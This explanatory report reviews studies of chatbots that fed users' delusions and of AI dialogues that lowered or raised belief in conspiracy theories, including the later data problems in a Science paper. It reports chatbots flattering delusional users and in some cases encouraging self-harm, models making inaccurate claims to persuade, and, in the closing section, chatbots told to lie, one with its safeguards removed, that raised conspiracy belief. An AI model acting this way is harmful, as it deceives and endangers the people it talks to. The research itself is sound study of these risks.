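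Between September 2025 and January 2026, some participants answered a call for volunteers about chatbots that might cause harm. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people emotionally harmed by AI, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated. The researchers excluded chat logs that showed no signs of delusion, couldn't be read or weren't in English. This left 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. A language model labelled them for 28 behaviours, and its labels matched those of the majority of human raters about 78% of the time on a test sample.

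The chatbots behaved sycophantically in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5%, they said the user or the user's ideas had grand significance, and in 21% they presented themselves as sentient. They sometimes explained away evidence against a user's theory. One person began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. One participant died by suicide. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

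The 70% figure needs some care because Moore and colleagues count a reply as sycophantic if it restates what the user said to signal understanding, which chatbots do in plenty of harmless conversations. We also can't tell how unusual these logs are without logs from people who used chatbots as heavily but had no delusions.

We can't estimate from these logs how often chatbot users become delusional, because the researchers selected people who showed signs of delusion. We also can't tell whether the chatbots caused the delusions, since someone who is becoming delusional for other reasons may steer a chatbot towards the delusion. Mehta and colleagues note that an experiment to test this would be unethical, because it would mean trying to induce delusions.

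In the conversations Mehta and colleagues analyzed, chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, compared with 15.3% for users. A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved in about half a turn. The effect of the chatbot's own delusional messages on its later ones took about two and a half turns to halve, so it could build up. If these effects are causal, a chatbot that has affirmed something false may keep affirming it after the user has stopped pushing. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after endorsing a delusion. Existing tests typically check only how chatbots respond to a simulated user who has one.

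## What did the conspiracy-belief dialogues find, and do the results still stand?

A chatbot can also argue against what a user believes. In the best-known experiments of this kind, published in the journal *Science* in September 2024, Americans who believed a conspiracy theory talked for about eight minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. Costello, Pennycook and Rand say in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that this challenges the common view that such theories meet psychological needs and therefore resist evidence. In June 2026, *Science* warned readers about problems with the study's data, and the researchers have since released a corrected version.

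### The experiment as a participant met it

In the first experiment, participants began by rating 15 well-known conspiracy theories. Each then named a theory they found credible, which didn't have to be on the list, and described the evidence that had convinced them. For example, a participant might write that NASA staged the moon landings and point out that the flag seems to wave. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time, condensed each answer into a single sentence. Participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). This was their focal belief, which the conversation would be about.

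The study then randomly assigned 60% of participants to a debunking dialogue, in which the chatbot was told to argue against the participant's conspiracy belief and "very effectively persuade" her. The chatbot received her explanation of the belief and her rating of it, so it could start with the flag on the moon and explain that a rod held up the top edge. The dialogue lasted three rounds, and the chatbot's messages often ran to hundreds of words.

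The other 40% talked to the same model about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards, they all rated their sentence again.

The second experiment followed nearly the same steps but left out the list of 15 theories, in case reading it had made people more likely to report a belief. It also blocked pasting so participants couldn't easily have a chatbot write their answers. Both experiments included only people who described a genuine conspiracy theory and rated their belief in it at 50 or higher.

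### What a fall of 20% means

Belief in the focal theory fell by 21.4% from its starting level in the first experiment's debunking group and by 1.0% in the control group. In the second experiment, the drops were 19.4% and 2.9%. On the 100-point scale, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second.

The figures for the first experiment imply that the debunking group's average rating fell from about 82 to about 65. The scale labels 75 as "probably true", so the average fell from a little above "probably true" to between that and "uncertain".

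After the conversation, 27.4% of the debunking group rated their theory below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Nearly three-quarters of the debunking group still thought their theory was at least as likely to be true as false.

The average fall of 17 points seems to have been spread unevenly across participants, though not so unevenly that one person in five moved by 85 points and nobody else moved at all. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the debunking dialogue with new participants in *Just the Facts*, the standard deviation of the ratings grew from 15.6 before the conversation to 24.6 after it. Everyone had started in the upper half of the scale, but the ratings spread out because some people changed their minds a great deal and others hardly at all.

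This also affects the standardised effect size, which was 1.15 in the first experiment. Participants needed a rating of at least 50 to enter, so their ratings before the conversation were unusually close together, with a standard deviation of about 15. Dividing the 16.8 points by 24.6 instead would give an effect size of about 0.7. That is still much larger than the average of 0.16 that the 2024 paper cites from a review of other attempts to counter conspiracy theories, though many of those attempts had different aims, such as making people resistant in advance.

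### Ten days and two months later

The researchers recontacted participants in the first experiment after ten days and after two months. Among those in the debunking group who answered, belief had not changed significantly since the conversation ended. The estimated change after two months was 0.03 points, with a confidence interval of about 2 points either way.

About 16% of participants were missing at ten days and about 32% at two months, with almost equal shares from both groups. People who dropped out of the debunking group had started with about the same level of belief as those who stayed. But the conversation could still have affected these two sets of people differently, since someone who found the chatbot irritating might be less willing to come back.

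Costello and colleagues assumed that participants who dropped out had returned to their original belief, and still found an effect of 12.7 points. They counted 14% of participants as missing, but 32% were missing at two months. If we make the same assumption about that 32%, the original effect of 16.8 points falls to about 11. Selective dropout could explain some of the lasting effect, but it would have to be extreme to explain all of it.

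Selective dropout may have occurred in a later study. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran dialogues debunking conspiracy theories about the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk within days of his death. They found some evidence that whether people returned for the follow-up depended on their group and how strongly they believed the theory after the conversation.

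Beliefs also drift without a chatbot. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2024) mentions a study that tracked Australians and New Zealanders for seven months and found that some people's conspiracy beliefs came and went. Beliefs also drifted in the uncorrected group in Corbett and Tangen's experiment on myths about psychology. It therefore matters that the 2024 study also compared the debunking group with the control group at each follow-up, where the effect reportedly remained.

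### Did people become more accurate or just more doubtful?

Participants in the first experiment rated the list of 15 theories again after the conversation. The average rating of the theories they had not discussed with the chatbot fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Two months later, the debunking group's average was still 2.5 points below where it had started.

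These averages include many theories the participant had never believed. For theories people had rated above 50, belief fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 in the control group. The control group's ratings probably fell because high ratings tend to be lower the second time. After two months, the difference between the groups was 5.3 points.

The conversations could have made people more doubtful of everything, including conspiracies that really happened. To check this, the researchers included three real ones in the list, among them MK Ultra, a CIA programme of mind-control experiments. The gap between people's ratings of true and false conspiracies widened by 1.5 points more in the debunking group than in the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. This is weak evidence that people became better at telling the two apart.

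We also can't tell whether the chatbot would have talked people out of a true belief. Fewer than 20 people in the second experiment (1.2% of participants) named a real conspiracy. The chatbot raised their belief by an estimated 6.5 points, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

People in the debunking group also said they were more willing to unfollow or ignore social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Both intentions rose by about 0.4 standard deviations. Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory didn't change significantly, but few had been willing in the first place.

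The researchers also tried to measure behaviour. They had GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory and asked the participant to sign it. Online workers later judged 404 of these petitions and found that only 49% opposed the theory, so the researchers had to discard the measure. One participant who thought the government was hiding aliens got a petition for greater transparency about aliens. The model had argued against such beliefs in conversation but often wrote petitions that assumed they were true, much as the models in *Knowing but Not Correcting* failed to correct false premises that came with a task.

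### People with strong beliefs

The effect occurred "even among participants with deeply entrenched beliefs", according to the 2024 paper's abstract, but it was smaller for them. Among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by 5.8 points more than in the control group, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 11.4. Among the tenth of participants who believed most strongly in conspiracy theories in general, the effect was 9.1 points. For theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election, the effect was 10.6 points, and for theories about COVID-19 it was 11.8.

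Later experiments give less clear evidence on whether committed people are harder to persuade. In *Just the Facts*, the effect was 9.8 points among people who rated their theory as very important and 14.7 among everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud and found the largest decreases in belief among those who had believed most strongly, though their belief also had the most room to fall.

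These samples probably include few people who organise their lives around a conspiracy theory. According to the 2024 paper, such a conversation might fail to persuade members of conspiracy groups.

### Was the chatbot telling the truth?

A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims the chatbot made in example conversations chosen to represent the 11 most common kinds of conspiracy theory. The fact-checker rated 127 (99.2%) as true, one (0.8%) as misleading and none as false, and found no political bias in any of them.

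None of the 128 claims was false, which would suggest that at most 2% or 3% of all the chatbot's claims were false if the 128 were a random sample. But they came from a small number of conversations, so that limit is less certain. Rating claims one by one also can't show whether the chatbot presented true evidence selectively.

The chatbot had instructions to argue against whatever theory the participant named. Leaving out the other side may do little harm when a theory is plainly false, but Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, describes trying a public version of the chatbot on a theory still in dispute, that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. The chatbot argued against that too. Costello and colleagues later showed that a chatbot with the opposite instructions can raise belief in conspiracy theories.

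### What was wrong with the data

In February 2026, the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, gave the paper its Newcomb Cleveland Prize. That June, *Science* issued an expression of concern, which is not a retraction but a notice that a journal is looking into a possible problem with a paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says that the researchers' analysis had not applied the screening rules as the paper described them, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. These faults had made it hard for others to reproduce some of the paper's exact figures.

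Some of the inconsistencies appear in the version of the paper that *Science* accepted. Its abstract gives the number of believers as 2,190, but its methods section gives 774 in the first experiment and 1,553 in the second, a total of 2,327. The numbers of men, women and others in the second experiment add up to only 1,407, which is how many would be left after removing the 9.4% who said the chatbot had summarised their belief wrongly. The researchers probably removed those people for some counts and not for others.

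On 29 September 2026, the researchers released corrected files in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. After screening, the corrected data include 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The main results use the 2,044 of these 2,094 people who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The files also record which attempt the researchers kept when someone took part more than once.

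The revised abstract still gives a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. According to the expression of concern, the researchers reported that their corrected results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and "substantive size". The more exact figures above, such as the 16.8 points, come from the 2024 version and may change slightly. *Science* was still evaluating the corrections in June, and it appears not to have published a correction notice by early December 2026.

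The screening problem is unlikely to have created the effect. The screening rules depend on what people wrote and how they rated their belief before the conversation, so a mistake in applying them should affect the debunking and control groups about equally. The effect of the spliced rows is harder for outsiders to judge because it depends on what those rows contained. Lead author Thomas Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings would change.

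### Have other experiments found the same thing?

New experiments are better evidence than reanalyzing the old data. The most informative one is the second study in *Just the Facts*, which used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and again included a control group that talked about something else. Belief fell by 14.6 points in the debunking group, from 80.5 to 65.9, and by 1.4 points in the control group. Among people who started above 50, 23.1% of the debunking group ended below 50, compared with 1.5% of the control group. The researchers also ran a small supplementary experiment in 2024 through Lucid, a survey company whose participants tend to pay less attention.

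| Experiment | Fall in belief beyond the control group's | 95% interval | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 2024 | 16.8 points | 13.8 to 19.7 | 1.15 |
| Second experiment, 2024 | 12.3 points | 10.1 to 14.7 | 0.79 |
| Lucid participants, 2024 | 11.0 points | 5.9 to 16.1 | 0.53 |
| Repeat with GPT-5.2, 2026 | 13.1 points | 9.7 to 16.5 | 0.88 |

The first experiment gave the largest estimate, and a similar experiment would probably find an effect closer to 11 to 13 points. The effect was about 7 points for theories about very recent events.

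The same core team ran all four experiments in the table, so results from other researchers matter more. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. It gives no figures, so we can't compare the size of the effects. Corbett and Tangen, working separately, found a large fall in belief in myths about psychology, though few of those myths involve a secret plot.

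Dollman's analysis provides much weaker evidence, though it is sometimes mentioned as another replication. It uses data from visitors to debunkbot.com, a website the researchers opened when the paper came out, where anyone could argue with the chatbot. After the conversation, 61% were less certain of their theory, 23% gave the same rating as before, and 17% were more certain.

The website had no control group, so we can't tell how many of these people would have changed their rating anyway. Likewise, the chatbot may not be what made the 17% more certain. Some visitors didn't believe the theory they had entered, since 6% rated it at 0 both before and after. The most common pattern, at 9%, was a rating of 100 both times. Dollman suspects that some of the people who gave these extreme ratings were trolling.

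### Were participants saying what the researchers wanted to hear?

A participant who has just read three long messages against her conspiracy theory can guess that the researchers hope she will lower her rating of how much she believes it. She might do so to be polite. A control group doesn't rule this out, because people who talked about cats and dogs got no such hint about what the researchers hoped for.

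In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told one group in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points in that group and by 10.9 in the group that wasn't told, a difference that could be due to chance. If people were mostly trying to please the researchers, announcing the aim might have made the fall larger. But the chatbot's first reply makes its aim fairly obvious, so the group that wasn't told may soon have worked it out. The experiment also could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points.

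Another group in the same study gives a stronger reason to doubt that politeness explains the fall in belief. Their chatbot also told them their theory was false and tried to persuade them, but it had instructions not to use evidence or reasoned argument. Belief fell by only 3.8 points. These participants could see just as easily what answer was expected of them, so politeness probably accounts for no more than a few points of the usual fall.

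The effect's persistence after two months also makes politeness a less likely explanation, since people would have had to remember which answer would please. The evidence still lacks a test in which people lose something by changing their minds. The petitions might have come close to such a test if they had opposed the right things.

Another problem is that the sentence participants rated often included the evidence they had given, such as the waving flag. A participant might lower her rating because she now accepts that the flag proves nothing, while remaining just as sure that NASA faked the landings. *Just the Facts* tested this by leaving such evidence out of the sentence for one group. Belief in that group fell by 13.3 points, no less than in the group with the usual wording. Asking people to rate the theory before they explained their evidence also made no detectable difference.

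### Paid volunteers and everyone else

The participants in nearly all of these experiments were Americans who take surveys online for money. They had to be willing to write about their beliefs, and the researchers excluded people whose writing was careless or incoherent. Someone who thinks universities are part of the conspiracy is unlikely to sign up, and payment gives participants a reason to read messages they might otherwise close.

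Very few people left the conversations early. Overall dropout rates in the 2024 paper were 1.8% and 3.7%, with no sign of a difference between the groups. In the 2026 repeat, 5.1% of the debunking group left before giving a second rating, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Assuming that those people hadn't changed their minds reduced the effect only slightly, to 12.5 points.

The public website gives some idea of who uses the chatbot without being paid. More than 30,000 people visited it, but most left without finishing a conversation. Those who finished and gave their details were mostly white and highly educated, and 68% identified as Democrats or leaned that way. About a third of visitors asked the researchers not to use their data, and Dollman points out that researchers would most like to study people that suspicious. The 2024 paper says it is "quite unlikely" that many entrenched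 believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot.

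## What made those dialogues work, and for which beliefs?

Debunking dialogues might change people's minds because of the facts, the back-and-forth, or the chatbot's politeness and lack of an obvious political side. If the facts are responsible, a well-informed friend or even a good letter might work too. If people are persuaded because they think computers are neutral, the effect could disappear once they stop thinking so.

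The researchers who ran the dialogues mostly credit the facts. Combined with work on political persuasion, their explanation has three premises:

- People become less sure of a conspiracy theory when they see relevant evidence and arguments against it.
- The evidence works best when it answers the reasons the person herself gives.
- Larger amounts of evidence change minds more, and a chatbot can supply more than a person can.

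The premise about counterevidence has good experimental support, and the one about quantity has some. Researchers have hardly tested the one about tailoring.

### Eight versions of the same dialogue

In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,290 believers to eight versions of the dialogue, all running on GPT-4. One closely repeated the original, and each of the others changed one feature:

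| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Inform only | Told the chatbot to inform people instead of persuading them | 11.6 |
| Short replies | Told the chatbot to be as brief as it could while still persuading | 13.8 |
| Debate | Presented the conversation to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Announced aim | Told participants the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
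| Bare statement | Left the participant's evidence out of the sentence she rated | 13.3 |
| Early rating | Asked for the first rating before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | Told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the chatbot without facts did detectably worse than the original. Brevity or friendliness may still matter a little, but Costello and colleagues estimated a probability of at least 97% that each of the other variants kept at least half of the original effect.

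The preprint's 2025 version reported no effect for the chatbot without facts. In the November 2026 version, the 3.8-point fall is statistically significant, though ratings also drop slightly without any debunking.

The chatbot without facts averaged 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions, and used analogies and appeals to feeling instead. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked the participant to think about the people affected, such as the victims of 9/11. The experiment therefore compares evidence with emotional appeals rather than with no persuasion at all. If some believers resented being asked to think of the victims, the difference in results between the versions overstates how much the facts contributed.

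A lack of warmth can't explain the gap, because this chatbot tried to build rapport as much as the original did. The inform-only chatbot tried much less to build rapport, and belief fell just as far.

Costello and colleagues also analyzed the chatbot's first message. Each standard deviation increase in facts and rebuttal was associated with a further 4.9-point fall in belief, and the same increase in citing sources and experts with a 3.2-point fall. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no clear association with belief change. These are correlations, and a theory that is easy to refute would both give the chatbot more facts to use and make people easier to persuade. Participants who had lowered their ratings mostly said that facts and logic had persuaded them, although people don't always know what changed their minds.

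### Does the evidence have to answer the person's own reasons?

In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, which had 903 participants, one group read a single message instead of having a conversation. The model wrote each message in response to the participant's belief and their reasons for it. Belief fell by 10.3 points more in this group than in one that chatted about something unrelated, which is about 79% of the full dialogue's effect (plausible range 58% to 101%). Arguing back and forth is therefore not essential to reduce belief. But every message addressed its reader's own reasons, so the experiment could not measure how much this tailoring mattered.

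A generic rebuttal, such as a leaflet answering the popular claims, would miss much of what people believe. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, participants explained why they believed such theories. Of the claims they made in support of the Great Replacement, which alleges a plot to replace white populations, 60% were each made by only one person.

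Costello and colleagues compared a chatbot with a list of 15 checked facts in two experiments on conspiracy theories about recent attacks on politicians and activists. The chatbot lowered belief more than the list did, by 5.6 points in one experiment and 6.5 in the other. Tailoring could explain the difference, but so could the fact that the chatbot argued against the theory, while the list left readers to draw their own conclusions.

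In political persuasion, however, personalising the arguments seems to add little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue for set positions on 707 issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Giving a model information about the participant in advance made it only 0.4 points more persuasive on average on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point.

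One of those methods gave the model the participant's explanation of her view, which is close to what a debunking chatbot receives. The result doesn't rule out that tailoring matters, because a model that started without that explanation could still get her reasons from the conversation. A more direct test would show some participants a rebuttal written for someone who believed the same theory for different reasons. If it worked as well as a rebuttal written for them, the chatbot's advantage would come from its information about the theory rather than about the believer.

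### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues also told their models to use one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. The instruction to provide facts and evidence was the most persuasive, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. On average, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change.

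*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of quantity more directly in a later set of experiments. It compared chatbots with human persuaders, including champion debaters who had researched the issues and practised against the AI. The chatbots beat the debaters by about 4 points while making around 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a chatbot to the debaters' typing speed and message length, its claims fell to about 12 and its advantage disappeared.

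The slowed chatbot wrote less of everything, so the missing claims may not be the only cause. But participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by nearly twice as much as their ratings of how understood they felt. We would expect this if the main change was that the chatbot gave less information.

This seems to conflict with the short replies in *Just the Facts*, which contained about a third fewer claims than the original (17.7 instead of 26.2 per conversation) and worked at least as well. The results are easier to reconcile if each claim adds less than the one before. Suppose persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, the scale on which Hackenburg and colleagues plotted their results. Cutting 37 claims to 12 cost the chatbot 4.2 points, so cutting 26.2 to 17.7 should cost

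4.2 × ln(26.2 ÷ 17.7) ÷ ln(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.5 points

*Just the Facts* couldn't have detected a loss that small. More evidence seems to help, but a moderate amount produces most of the effect.

The claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 political experiments, the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They also trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose replies for open models such as Llama. This made the models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

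The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of those were inaccurate. The average was fewer than 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Someone talking to the most persuasive chatbots would therefore read six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation from the same experiments.

These models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to come from falsehoods. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce many facts may run out of true ones. In the comparison with human persuaders, participants were hardly more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were wrong, and accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasion.

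The importance of facts in these policy debates fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that sycophantic chatbots harden political opinions mainly by supplying one-sided facts.

### Does it matter that the facts come from a machine?

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. All 955 actually talked to GPT-4o, which had instructions to debunk a belief the participant had named. The label made no significant difference, and neither did instructing GPT-4o to write more like a person. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points.

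Not everyone in the expert group accepted the label; 45% showed in their writing that they thought their partner was human, while 21% suspected an AI. More people in that group left before the end (47.5% compared with 42.7%), but the result held when the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind.

A newer experiment, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), found that a chatbot reduced belief more when people thought it was human. The final sample was 554 people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Claude Sonnet 4 argued against a conspiracy theory about the pandemic that each participant believed. Belief fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13 among those who thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker.

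The true difference is probably smaller. The researchers removed 87 people from the human-label group because they doubted that their partner was human, which left about 182. People that suspicious may also be harder to persuade, and similar people stayed in the AI group. If the 87 had changed as much as the AI group did, the human label's advantage would shrink from 6 points to 4. If they hadn't changed at all, it would shrink to less than 2.

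Neither study supports the idea that debunking works because people defer to a machine they see as neutral. Ballot and colleagues expected the AI label to help, but participants saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed human.

Trust still plays some part. When Costello and colleagues pooled three of their experiments, the dialogues lowered belief by about 2 points more for each additional point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Even people with fairly low trust lowered their belief by about 11 points more than the control group. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested the effect of giving people reason to think a chatbot is politically biased. People in the group with the strongest treatment rated the chatbot 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. Good evidence can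 overcome some distrust, but a company with a partisan reputation would start at a disadvantage.

### Antisemitism, elections and breaking news

Many people in the original experiments picked old theories, such as those about the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Later experiments looked at beliefs that are closer to people's identities or to current events. The table compares each debunking chatbot with a chat about something unrelated:

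| Theories about | Believers in the experiment | Model | Additional fall in belief | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish people | 1,224 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.1 points | About half of the change remained after a month |
| COVID-19 | 554 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.9 points | Measured in the same session only |
| The 2020 US election | 598 | GPT-4 Turbo | 3.1 or 4.4 points, depending on the analysis | Measured in the same session only |
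| The July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump | 472 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.0 points | Follow-up asked about a different event |
| The killing of Charlie Kirk in 2025 | 1,042 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 points | Follow-up asked about a different event |

The antisemitism experiment had by far the largest effect, close to those in the 2024 study (whose main result holds in the corrected data). One group in the experiment read only that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy theory. The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 9.3 points more than this statement did. As in *Just the Facts*, giving people reasons worked much better than just telling them they were wrong.

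The dialogue was less effective for participants who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories overall and for those who viewed Jews least favourably. It didn't significantly change attitudes to Jews on average. Among the 266 people who started with an unfavourable view, ratings of Jews rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group, but the difference was no longer significant in a direct comparison a month later.

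The figure of one half for the lasting effect on belief comes from Rabb and colleagues, who estimated that 49% of each person's immediate change was still visible a month later. But average belief in the debunking group had barely recovered, going from 82 before the conversation to 67 afterwards and 70 a month later. Much of the fading in the effect came from the control group, whose belief drifted down without any debunking.

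Changes in political opinions faded more than changes in conspiracy beliefs. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. In the comparison with human persuaders, an average shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 points five to ten months later. In the 2024 conspiracy study, the effect had not measurably faded after two months. The difference may arise because people hear new arguments about taxes or immigration every week and seldom hear any about the moon landings, but no experiment has tested this explanation.

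Belief in election fraud changed least. *Dialogues on Democracy* studied Republicans shortly before the 2024 election. Its first experiment had no comparison group that chatted about an unrelated topic. The second did, and it also included a chatbot instructed to reject the fraud claims without using facts. The chatbot that used facts lowered participants' confidence in their own statements about the election, but the one without facts didn't.

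In the planned analysis, participants' belief that fraud had changed the outcome fell by 2.8 points with facts and 3.3 without. This is the clearest exception to the idea that the dialogues work because of the facts they present, though the two chatbots ran on different models, which makes the comparison less reliable. In the first experiment, tailoring the arguments to people's values didn't help more than tailoring them to people's reasons. The dialogues in the second experiment barely changed people's views on how common illegal voting is in American elections.

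*Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, a study held by the University of Maryland, reports that most participants finished with views indistinguishable from those they started with. The 2024 study found an effect of 10.6 points for theories about the same election, but its participants chose election fraud when they could have named any conspiracy theory. Unlike the Maryland participants, they also weren't all Republicans weeks away from voting again. The Maryland study reports that the chatbot made unsupported claims and drifted from its instructions, so we can't attribute the failure to stubborn participants alone.

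A chatbot has few facts to use when an event is only days old. The researchers ran the Trump experiment 3 to 11 days after the shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives. Compared with dialogues on older theories, Gemini spent less of the conversation on evidence and reasoning and more on urging caution, asking open questions and recommending reliable sources. Belief still fell by 7 points. Pointing out that nobody yet has evidence for a plot is itself an argument. Costello and colleagues also suggest that new beliefs may be easier to change because the people who hold them have little evidence too.

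More information was available about the man who killed Kirk, and Gemini argued much as it would about an older theory, but the effect was about the same size. In 34 conversations, Gemini wrongly told participants that Kirk hadn't been murdered. Excluding those conversations barely changed the immediate results, but a chatbot that denies a widely reported killing could give a distrustful person a new reason to suspect a cover-up.

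The researchers also tested whether debunking one theory makes people more sceptical of the next. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, the police caught another armed man on his property. People who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of saying that the truth about this second incident would be hidden from most people. In the Kirk experiment, the researchers found no similar effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later. Belief in popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower in the debunking group, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for which participants had come back.

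### Ordinary misconceptions

About half the participants in Boissin and colleagues' experiment couldn't name a conspiracy theory they believed, so the researchers asked them for a belief that most experts would reject, along the lines of coffee stunting growth. Belief in these claims fell by only 5 points, half as much as for conspiracy theories, and there was no control group to show how much of that drop would have happened anyway.

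Corbett and Tangen's correcting chatbot, by contrast, lowered belief in psychology myths by 39 points. Their participants chose from a fixed list of claims that textbooks refute, while Boissin and colleagues' participants could name any belief that a model judged to conflict with expert opinion. A chatbot may have a decisive answer to the claim that we use only 10% of our brains, but a less clear one to someone's faith in a home remedy. If so, the size of the effect depends at least as much on the quality of the available evidence as on whether the belief involves a conspiracy. The father's belief about coffee should then be fairly easy to correct.

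### A chatbot that only asks questions

*Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, tested a gentler method. The chatbot asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory and then what reservations they had, without presenting facts or saying that the theory was false. Other participants reflected on their reasons or their reservations without a chatbot. All participants had rated their belief in a conspiracy theory between 6 and 9 out of 10, so the experiment left out people who were completely certain.

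Belief fell in every group, and the chatbot did no better than reflection alone. Some of the drop may have occurred because people usually rate a strong belief lower the second time. When the researchers had people reflect on ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, confidence fell about as much. Asking people for doubts seems to make them doubt whatever the subject, which is a drawback if they were right. Neither the questions nor the reflection had a significant effect on the people most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere.

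Unlike this questioning chatbot, all the debunking chatbots had instructions to disagree. The election researchers told their chatbot not to give any impression of agreeing, even in the version without facts. The inform-only chatbot in *Just the Facts* still had to supply counterarguments. None of the participants had to ask whether their belief was true, because the researchers had already decided that the chatbot would say it wasn't.

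## Can the same kind of conversation make people believe false things?

Several of the researchers behind the debunking dialogues have also tested whether a chatbot can increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued either for it, which they call "bunking", or against it. The paper first reported three studies, and a version from July 2026 adds a fourth, for a total of 3,996 participants. With an ordinary version of GPT-4o, bunking raised belief about as much as debunking lowered it.

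### Starting from "I'm not sure"

The debunking studies recruited believers, who have little room to become more convinced. This time, each participant described a theory they were unsure about. A language model checked that the answer expressed doubt, and the main analysis included only people who then rated the theory between 25 and 75 out of 100, so a chatbot could move them in either direction. Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it.

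Participants could send up to ten messages. In the first two studies, the chatbot's instructions told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie and invent evidence. The third study added a truth constraint, an instruction to use only accurate claims. These are the average changes in belief on the 100-point scale:

| Study | Participants | Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
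|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,092 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | 814 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | 818 | Standard GPT-4o with the truth constraint | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first study, participants' average belief in the theories started at about 55 and ended near 69 after bunking or near 43 after debunking. That study used a tampered model, but the effect doesn't appear to depend on the tampering. The standard model argued for the theories just as readily, and the small difference between the two models' effects could be due to chance.

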